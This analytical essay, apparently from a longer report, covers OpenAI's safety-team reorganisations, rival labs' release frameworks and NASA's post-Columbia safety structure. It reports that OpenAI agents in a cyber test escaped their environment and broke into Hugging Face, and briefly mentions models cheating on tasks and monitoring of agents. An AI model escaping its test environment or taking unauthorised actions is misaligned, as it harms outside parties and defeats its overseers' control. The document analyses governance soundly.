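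Scarcity is a more sympathetic explanation. Every AI company was short of chips in 2023, and giving up a fifth of them would have been hard. But if the pledge meant a fixed set of chips, those chips made up a smaller share of OpenAI's capacity every month. At fourfold growth, they would have been about 6% of it by the time the team dissolved. The team's requests should therefore have become easier to grant, though demand from customers and new models may have risen even faster. Five of Kahn's sources said that access got worse after the board crisis.

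That timing is the best evidence that the crisis harmed the team. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments about compute, and he had just helped to fire Sam Altman, who would now have the final say. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, since losing its most senior advocate would hurt a team more if it was already short of compute.

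An ordinary reorganisation explains less of what happened. After the resignations, OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. The headline of Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* is friendly to the change, though Holmes also thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. It is normal for a company to merge a team that has just lost both its leaders, but that can't explain why managers had been refusing the team's requests for months beforehand.

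Leike's explanation was a disagreement about priorities, and the reply from Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, more or less confirms the disagreement. They wrote that safety work had to "match the stakes of each new model". As Kahn reads their post, OpenAI would put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future models safe. Sutskever took the opposite view in his 2026 testimony, calling the team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Altman and Brockman's position is defensible, since research on today's models gives quick feedback and nobody knows how companies will build a superintelligent system.

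Salib, a law professor, rejects the possibility that the work had become obsolete. He argues that Leike and Sutskever could have moved to well-paid capability research if their own field no longer mattered, and that ten months is a very short time to stop believing in an existential threat. These are good arguments, but his conclusion, that either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously or the people who left were deluded, is too stark. OpenAI's leaders may still have feared advanced AI but expected the danger to come from the next model or two, in which case they would have wanted safety staff working on those. Sutskever also said when he left that he trusted OpenAI to build AGI safely, which is awkward for Salib's argument. It is uncertain how much weight that statement deserves, given what he later said under oath and given that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time threatened the shares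 of people who criticised it.

Most of the evidence fits the view that OpenAI's leaders never wanted long-term alignment research as much as the announcement implied, and that after November 2023 nobody on the team could make them fund it. In Selznick's terms, the team had a title and a public role, but its real influence depended on one man's position. When he lost that position, the published pledge gave the rest of the team very little leverage.

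### Where the people and the research went

The departures continued through the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left in August. He described it as "people sort of individually giving up". His count covers more than the Superalignment team, and he had already left, but OpenAI's statement to Goldman didn't dispute it. A firmer measure is that at least six of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left within nine months of publication: Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Jeff Wu and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information.

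Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May 2024 to lead a team working on much the same problems, including weak-to-strong generalisation and automated alignment research. Burns and Kirchner also moved there, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who said he wanted to concentrate on alignment but left Anthropic within months. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June. These critics of OpenAI therefore stayed in the industry. Anthropic gained an experienced alignment group without having to make a public pledge about compute, and OpenAI's leaders no longer had to argue with that group.

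Some of the work continued at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that several of the people who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified at the Musk trial that about 200 people there work on safety and that other teams do some of the old Superalignment research, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). That is about eight times the size of the team OpenAI dissolved, but the 200 include people who write policies, build product safeguards and run investigations. Kolter's figure doesn't show how many work on Superalignment's problem of how to supervise a system that its supervisors can't understand.

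The weak-to-strong experiment has done best of the team's projects. Burns and colleagues published their code, and anyone with two models of different sizes can run a version of the experiment, so researchers elsewhere could continue the work without OpenAI's chips. One follow-up, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), works out mathematical limits on how far a student can surpass its teacher. Under certain assumptions the student must beat the teacher by at least the amount the two disagree, and too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student learn the teacher's errors. The original experiments had shown the same overfitting. The rest of the programme needed more compute, which OpenAI never supplied at the scale it had promised, and one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

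## Does merging a safety team into research weaken it?

In May 2024, OpenAI moved the last Superalignment researchers into its research division. It has since reorganised its safety staff several times, mostly to bring them closer to research. Its executives argue that safety researchers do more good when they work beside the people who train the models. The worry is that safety researchers then report to a manager who is also responsible for finishing models.

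Safety staff help build a safer model, and they also judge whether the finished model is safe enough. Merging them into research might make them better at building safer models but worse at judging them.

At the end of 2023, OpenAI replaced its trust and safety division with three groups, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The groups were Superalignment; Safety Systems, which worked on deploying models safely; and Preparedness, which assessed what models could do. By August 2026, Superalignment was long gone, Safety Systems had an interim head, and OpenAI was publicly insisting that Preparedness still existed.

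### Two teams that gave advice

Miles Brundage was OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, and his team worked on whether the company and the world could cope with AGI. He resigned in October 2024 after more than six years, and OpenAI broke up the team. According to his farewell message, reproduced in the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's Substack, the team's economists had moved, or were about to move, to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. OpenAI would spread the others among other teams, and some projects would go to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new group called Mission Alignment.

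As OpenAI was breaking up the group that worked on AGI readiness, Brundage, who led it, said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He left on good terms, wanting more independence and fewer limits on what he published, and OpenAI offered to support his new work.

Mission Alignment lasted about sixteen months. In early 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven members elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the reassignments.

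How much alignment research ended when OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team depends on what the team did. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world* (dev.ua) reports that after the closure, a spokesperson instead described a support unit that had explained the company's mission to staff and the public. The spokesperson had a reason to play the team down, but Platformer also describes its purpose as promoting the mission, and seven people doing that probably did little technical research. OpenAI called the change routine and said the members were doing similar work in their new jobs, but didn't say what those jobs were (Data Phoenix, *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief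 futurist*).

So any project that Brundage handed to Achiam had lost its team twice by early 2026, and Achiam left OpenAI that July. Reorganisations can do this kind of damage unintentionally. In 2025 a former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that even from inside the company they could never tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

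### The merger of July 2026

A much bigger change came in the summer of 2026. On 10 July, the WIRED journalist Maxwell Zeff reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Zeff had seen a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

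Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, calls Glaese's role newly created and says the merger is the second time in under two years that OpenAI has put safety under a research lead. The title was not entirely new, since TechCrunch described Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, as vice president of research and safety when she left in November 2024. Heidecke's job had also covered model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities, so some of this work was already combined. Glaese ran alignment research before the merger, so it is too simple to describe the change as product-minded researchers taking over the safety staff.

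Chen explained the merger by saying that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

OpenAI was still carrying out the merger during its worst safety incident. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July, just after Zeff's article. The merger can't have been a response to the attack, and it is hard to see how a memo a few days old could have caused it. But according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), WIRED later described the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models as being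 in the middle of a messy reorganisation when the escapes came to light.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this on 18 August, but the two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest.

| Question | Financial Times | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the team still exist? | No, it closed at the end of July | Yes |
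| Who does the work? | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject, such as biology and cyber | Research leads for cyber, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
| Who is in charge? | Not named | Saachi Jain, "our head of safety" |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, notes that the division of the work by subject is undisputed. Her article first followed the Financial Times's account. The next day she added OpenAI's reply and admitted that she should have asked the company for comment beforehand. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) went further and apologised for inaccurate information. It understood the only change to be that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness.

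OpenAI's statement, which ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also prints, names three subject areas and a boss with many other duties, but nobody whose whole job is preparedness. Whether three leads under a general head of safety amount to a "team" depends partly on how the word is defined. It would help to know whether they share a budget and whether one of them combines the findings into a single judgement, but OpenAI hasn't published either fact.

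The Financial Times' account also makes the change look more abrupt than it was. When Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an earlier head of preparedness, stepped down in spring 2025, OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams already shared the preparedness work. The company had put governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose chair changes every year. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group in 2025. She left OpenAI in July 2026, by which time her one-year term should have ended.

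The job of running Preparedness has been unstable. Aleksander Mądry set the team up in 2023, and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research role in July 2024. Candela held the post for about eight months before becoming, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI hired Scandinaro in early 2026, and he had lost the title by August. None of the three held the post for a year. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power, which suggests that the position was weak well before the dispute over whether the team existed.

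### What the other companies do

The other companies don't publish full organisation charts, so a comparison has to rely on announcements and press reports of different ages.

Anthropic mixes the two approaches. Its alignment and interpretability researchers work inside the research organisation. In March 2026 it put its Frontier Red Team, which tests what models can do in areas such as cyberattack, into a new Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, a co-founder whose job is public benefit. Some of the people looking for dangerous abilities therefore report to someone who doesn't train models. But Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, has also been responsible for applying Anthropic's safety framework since October 2024. He has much the same conflict of duties as Glaese, and people worry about it less, perhaps because Anthropic's founders have a reputation for caring about safety. That reputation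 is weaker protection than a separate reporting line, because it could be lost if the person left.

Google made the same argument two years before OpenAI. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the company's Responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to where the models are built. Anca Dragan led an AI safety and alignment organisation there that covered both Gemini, Google's main model family, and longer-term research on AGI. In 2025, Google DeepMind also described a separate review council co-chaired by its chief operating officer. The council gives projects at least one set of reviewers who don't depend on the research managers, although they are still company staff.

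The example usually cited as a warning is Meta, which created a Responsible AI team in 2019 and broke it up in November 2023, sending most of the staff to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said at the time that it would keep investing in responsible AI. According to press accounts from that year, the team had already lost people in an earlier restructuring and had to negotiate with many other departments before it could act on its ideas. The team worked largely on problems such as bias, so its breakup wasn't a loss of alignment research in the strict sense. By early 2026 Meta had a director of alignment, Summer Yue, inside Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that trains its most capable models.

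xAI has the least structure to describe. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people had left an already small safety team, including the head of product safety. Elon Musk has answered this kind of criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job, and that a powerless department would only soothe outsiders. He has a point about powerless departments, which are Selznick's formal co-optation in a sentence. But when a job belongs to everyone it is difficult to say who failed to do it.

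All five companies now keep most of their alignment research close to model development. OpenAI is unusual mainly in how often it has reorganized, and in putting testing and research under one vice president within weeks of losing its head of safety.

### Closer to the models, or free to disagree?

The argument for integration starts from the fact that much of a model's behaviour comes from training, through the choice of data and of what to reward. A safety team that first sees a nearly finished model can test it and put filters around it, but fixing bad behaviour may mean going back to a stage that ended weeks ago. Zeff reports that GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in the same week as Chen's memo, showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Researchers would do better to catch such behaviour during training, and for that they need to be involved in the training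 itself.

Integration could also give safety researchers more compute. Superalignment was a separate team and still couldn't get the compute it asked for. If the head of research is also responsible for safety, safety projects no longer have to compete with another department for compute. They still have to compete with colleagues in their own department who want to train the next model, and Chen promised earlier involvement but no particular amount of compute.

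However, someone who helped build a model will find it harder to declare it unsafe, even when acting in good faith. A researcher who has spent three months reducing a model's tendency to cheat on tasks knows how much it has improved, but the launch decision depends on how much it still cheats. A manager with a release date has reason to listen to the researcher who sounds most optimistic. The shorter release cycles that Chen cites are a reason to coordinate better, but they also create the pressure that an independent reviewer is supposed to resist.

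The other argument for separation is that someone needs to see the whole risk. Constantin complained that no single team at OpenAI now has the full picture. A single office would still have to ask a biologist about biological risks and a security expert about cyber risks, so leaving each risk to its specialist works when the risks are independent. But the Hugging Face attack required a combination of agents that were good at hacking, a tendency to do things nobody had authorised, and a test environment with a way out. Three specialists could each have found their part worrying but tolerable. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain puts the parts together. She may well do so, but she reports to the people whose models she is assessing.

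Dismissals test a reporting line because they show who controls the careers of people who object. The Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, citing a "significant breach of trust". The researchers called the firings retaliation. One of them said that the head of safety delivered the news. Because the reasons are disputed, the case doesn't yet show what effect the merger had.

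### What NASA changed after Columbia

Other industries have argued about this for decades, and NASA is one of the best-documented cases. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

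The board that investigated the accident blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. NASA had strengthened its safety offices after losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986. But the shuttle programme paid for the safety staff who were supposed to check it, and those staff couldn't do detailed analysis of their own. In meetings they could approve the programme's work or argue with people who nearly always knew more. The programme could also waive its own rules. The board found that 3,233 of the 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and its crew were flying under waivers.

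It recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

NASA set up a version of this by 2005 and soon simplified it under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. In the later arrangement, an engineer with technical authority works on the programme every day but reports through a separate engineering chain to the agency's chief engineer. Safety staff have a similar chain, and the programme doesn't fund either chain. If an engineer and the programme manager can't agree, the dispute goes up both their chains and can reach the administrator.

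A disagreement tested the system in June 2006. The shuttle Discovery's fuel tank had shed a large piece of foam the year before, and NASA had since changed the tank but left some foam ramps as they were. The chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching until NASA fixed the ramps. Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, so the risk was mostly to the vehicle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

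A safe landing is weak evidence that Griffin was right, since shuttles had come home safely from many foam strikes before Columbia was lost to one. It matters more that two senior officials could tell him no in writing and keep their jobs, and that everyone knew who had accepted the risk and why. Independence didn't give the safety side the final decision, but it made overruling them visible. In 2003, NASA's managers had avoided that visibility by never fully debating the risk.

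The NASA case supports part of each side. Before 2003, NASA's safety staff were too far from the work to know enough about it and too dependent to have much power, and moving them to another building would have solved neither problem. Chen is right that a safety researcher who never works with the training team will usually lose the technical argument. But NASA's fix separated where people work from who pays them, promotes them and hears their appeals. OpenAI's merger puts safety researchers' daily work and line management under the same people. Researchers can still appeal to the Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the board, but they must first be willing to antagonize the manager who writes their performance review.

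The comparison with NASA is limited because NASA was a public agency that Congress could question, and it didn't lose customers to a competitor when a launch slipped. It also had written requirements for each part, so a waiver was easy to recognise. Nobody has a comparable specification for how a language model should behave, and alignment researchers are still inventing the tests. NASA's arrangement therefore suits alignment research poorly, since closeness to the models probably matters more there than independence. It suits preparedness work much better, because a company can write down in advance what result on a cyber or biology test would require more safeguards. On that view, OpenAI had a reasonable case for moving its alignment researchers under Glaese but a much weaker one for moving the testers with them.

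## Who has the authority to hold back a model?

NASA's administrator launched Discovery despite two written objections, and nobody doubted that the decision was his. Frontier companies have used their safety frameworks to try to settle who decides whether to release a model, setting out who examines it and who approves it. The power safety staff have in this process can vary widely.

An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. Someone with a veto can stop a launch but has to act to do so, usually late and against colleagues who have already written the announcement. A required gate blocks the launch by default until the model meets a stated condition or a named person signs. This makes a gate the easiest of the three for worried people to use, but whoever judges whether a model has passed, or can rewrite the condition, really controls it.

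### OpenAI: a committee that recommends

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In cybersecurity, a High model could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical one could find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against severe harm before it deploys a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

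The decision goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the model has reached a level. It can ask for deeper tests, including outside ones.
3. If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report on how harm could happen, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain.
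4. The group recommends a launch, more evaluation, or different launch conditions.
5. The chief executive, or a person he designates, decides.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, assigned testing and reporting to the company's Preparedness team. The 2025 version doesn't assign them to any named team, so the disputed reorganisation of July 2026 broke no rule on that point.

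OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises company leaders, who choose its members for one-year terms, pick its chair and can decide without it. OpenAI says the group can't "filibuster". Its influence comes mostly from the written record. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some exceptions for sensitive material, so a chief executive who overrules the group can't easily hide it from staff.

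The board committee has something closer to a veto. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorney general of Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within the framework's limits. But the committee's members are part-time directors who learn about a model mainly from the managers who want to launch it.

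The rules for Critical models were tested in August 2026. For cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was still promising to "evolve" the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as rewriting the whole rulebook, which is more than OpenAI had promised. By then some Astra training met new security requirements that the company had written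 in the previous few weeks, while much of the rest stayed paused. OpenAI did slow down, but it was writing the conditions for continuing when it already needed them.

The August rules do give safety staff one real power to stop work. Automated monitors now watch training runs and tests in which strong models use tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This power applies only to individual runs and gives those teams no say over a launch.

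### Anthropic: two signatures and a trust

Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, to what a model could do. Under the May 2025 version, staff tested the model and wrote a report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether the model could go ahead. The officer, Jared Kaplan, is responsible for carrying out the policy. Because both had to agree, he had something close to a veto, though his other role as chief science officer made him less independent.

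Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as similar to the old ones, so the same two people probably still decide. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also lists Responsible Scaling Officers among the people who make these decisions. Anthropic's reporting has changed more. It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it must argue that the benefits of its models justify the risks, and a roadmap of safety goals against which it grades itself. It calls those goals public targets, not hard commitments.

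The most unusual part of the chain is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and which the company set up to elect a majority of its directors. According to the list of changes in Anthropic (2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report since April 2026, and it must approve the reviewers. It also gets regular briefings. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that, under version 3.0, both the board and the Trust must approve a decision to go ahead if it rests partly on marginal risk, the extra danger one more model adds to a world that already has similar ones. The Trust can therefore veto such a decision, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is relying on marginal risk. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks give no such power to anyone outside management and the board.

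In the 2023 discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one commenter expected that the Trust would not be a meaningful check in practice. The commenter argued that the board of a public benefit corporation could already dismiss its chief executive for the public's benefit and win in court, provided it had properly considered the shareholders. Anthropic disclosed that year that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without its members' consent.

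Anthropic can also change the conditions, with its board's approval. On 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the security standard for its third safety level exempted all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously exempted only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under that level. Anthropic called the revision minor, and defending against a determined insider is very hard, but the change narrowed a requirement just before the company had to meet it. The policy required the board to approve such a change after consultation with the Trust, but it didn't require the Trust's consent.

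### Google DeepMind: an unnamed "governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes testing precisely but is vague about who decides whether to release a model. It sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without protections, and lower Tracked Capability Levels for some lesser risks. Staff run "early warning evaluations" designed to raise an alarm before a model reaches a critical level. If it reaches one, they must write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. External deployment is allowed only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the assessment.

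Google requires this gate but doesn't identify who operates it. The February 2025 version named internal councils that might do so, such as the AGI Safety Council. The new governance section is one paragraph about clearly defined responsibilities, with legal, compliance and safety reviews. It doesn't mention who settles a disagreement or who can overrule the decision. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin", which seems fair, but rates the update as an improvement overall. Google may well have a strict process, but an outsider can't tell whether anyone on the safety staff has a vote in it.

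### If a rival skips the safeguards

All three companies leave themselves room to relax their protections if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. This makes some sense, because filters on one model protect fewer people if anyone can already use an equally capable unprotected model to plan a cyberattack.

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind lets its reviewers consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them, and doesn't require an announcement when they do.

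OpenAI's conditions prevent it from having the weakest safeguards in the field, but they let it fall almost to the level of the company that does. Suppose every developer has safeguards of strength 10 and one drops to 2. OpenAI could go down to 3 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change, and so could any other company with the same rule. If they all did, every company except the first could truthfully claim to be doing better than a competitor.

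The marginal-risk argument also works badly for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because a rival's misaligned model doesn't make the developer's own model any safer to run. Google seems to accept this. Its reviewers can consider rivals' models when they assess misuse, but the corresponding list for misalignment does not include them. OpenAI's clause covers all its categories, including AI self-improvement.

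Anthropic made the biggest change. Under its original policy, its safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training if its models advanced faster than its ability to protect them. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. The policy now has one column for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing level of protection to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to withstand well-resourced attackers. Anthropic commits to following the industry column only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

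Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the best models. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that Google DeepMind's chief executive had also suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic also faced a practical problem. Two weeks before the change, it reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its AI research thresholds, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

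In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promise. But he thinks that it was a promise, that people relied on it, and that breaking it makes it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. He also quotes the benefits Anthropic claims for the old policy, such as getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. That influence depended partly on others believing that Anthropic would follow the policy.

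Mowshowitz is more persuasive about the promise than Anthropic is. A pledge to pause was always going to be hardest to keep when rivals were close, and Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge in 2023. From late 2024, a footnote in the old policy also let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the pledge before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. It may still be right that pausing alone would do little good, and that is a reason for companies to coordinate, which Anthropic now advocates.

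Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Every company has that discretion, and the old pledge was useful because it limited it. In November 2026 Anthropic used its discretion to delay its next model by six weeks, with a possible extension in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### What the gates cover

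Public release is the best-guarded step at all three companies. The rules get weaker for what happens earlier, inside the company.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model it rates High in cybersecurity. For a model it rates High in biology, it requires the corresponding safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. Google began to require safety cases for some large internal rollouts in 2025, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Its rule now covers "high-risk" internal deployment, but only for the capability levels that concern misalignment and AI research. A Google model that could seriously help with a cyberattack needs no approved protections against misuse until it is deployed externally.

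On paper, OpenAI has the strictest rule on further training, which requires it to halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google asks only for adequate security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work once its models can automate research, but doesn't commit to stopping.

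Companies are also handing AI research over to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues divide this handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. They describe the handoff of the work as nearly complete and the handoff of review as well advanced. OpenAI's reporting implies that it escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' activity for review. People still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

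There will be pressure to hand those decisions over to agents too. Suppose a project takes ten days, one of which is spent on a human decision. If agents do the other nine days' work in one day, the human decision takes half of the project's time, and a manager will want to shorten it. The human decision may also lose its value even if it is still formally required. Agents already build test environments and summarise the results, so the person who signs off may be relying on evidence produced by models much like the one being tested.

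The frameworks mostly deal with this by measuring how much AI speeds up research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement when it is as useful to each researcher as a good mid-career engineer, and this level triggers only security controls. Anthropic's threshold is met by a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or by a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If compute and algorithms together normally multiply effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its definition of dramatic acceleration.

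These thresholds describe what AI can do, and none of them limits which decisions a company may give it. OpenAI's framework does specify that if the chief executive delegates a launch decision, it must be to "a person". Anthropic recommends that the industry as a whole consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence in a risk assessment once AI does much of the research behind it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes legal speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to prevent fully automated AI self-improvement, although he considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

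| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Version 2 (April 2025); revision promised in August 2026 | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Who tests and reports | Staff, no team named | Staff | Staff, sometimes with outside experts |
| Who reviews or recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Outside reviewers of Risk Reports, approved by the Trust | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviews |
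| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Probably still the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Board and its safety committee | Board; the Trust must also approve if the case rests on marginal risk | Not stated |
| If rivals are less careful | May relax, on stated conditions | Follows industry recommendations only if rivals do | May weigh rivals' models when judging misuse |
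| Internal use | Safeguards at High cyber level; monitoring since August 2026 | Covered in Risk Reports | Approval for high-risk use at AI research and misalignment levels |
| Further training | Safeguards at Critical, or halt | Free to pause, no pledge to | Weight security only |
| AI doing the research | High and Critical levels for self-improvement | Threshold for automated research | Levels for faster and fully automated research |

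### The limits of a board's power

A board can reverse a launch only if the chief executive obeys, and its last resort is to replace him. OpenAI's directors tried to replace theirs on 17 November 2023. No investor had a seat on the non-profit board that controlled the company, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, and the directors' legal duty was to the mission. Few boards could have more formal freedom to put safety before profit.

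Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman, announcing only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Many of them were also waiting for a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were off the board.

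Nobody had to challenge the directors' legal authority. Hirschman's threat of exit, which can give a dissenter influence, here helped the chief executive, because most of the company's value lay in the employees who were threatening to leave. The board could have kept control of OpenAI's name and computers but been left with almost no staff.

The crisis was not a dispute over a release, and a law firm's review in 2024 concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused the firing. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a podcast interview that year that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and directors can't hold back a model they haven't heard about. OpenAI now briefs its safety committee on major releases, which helps with this problem.

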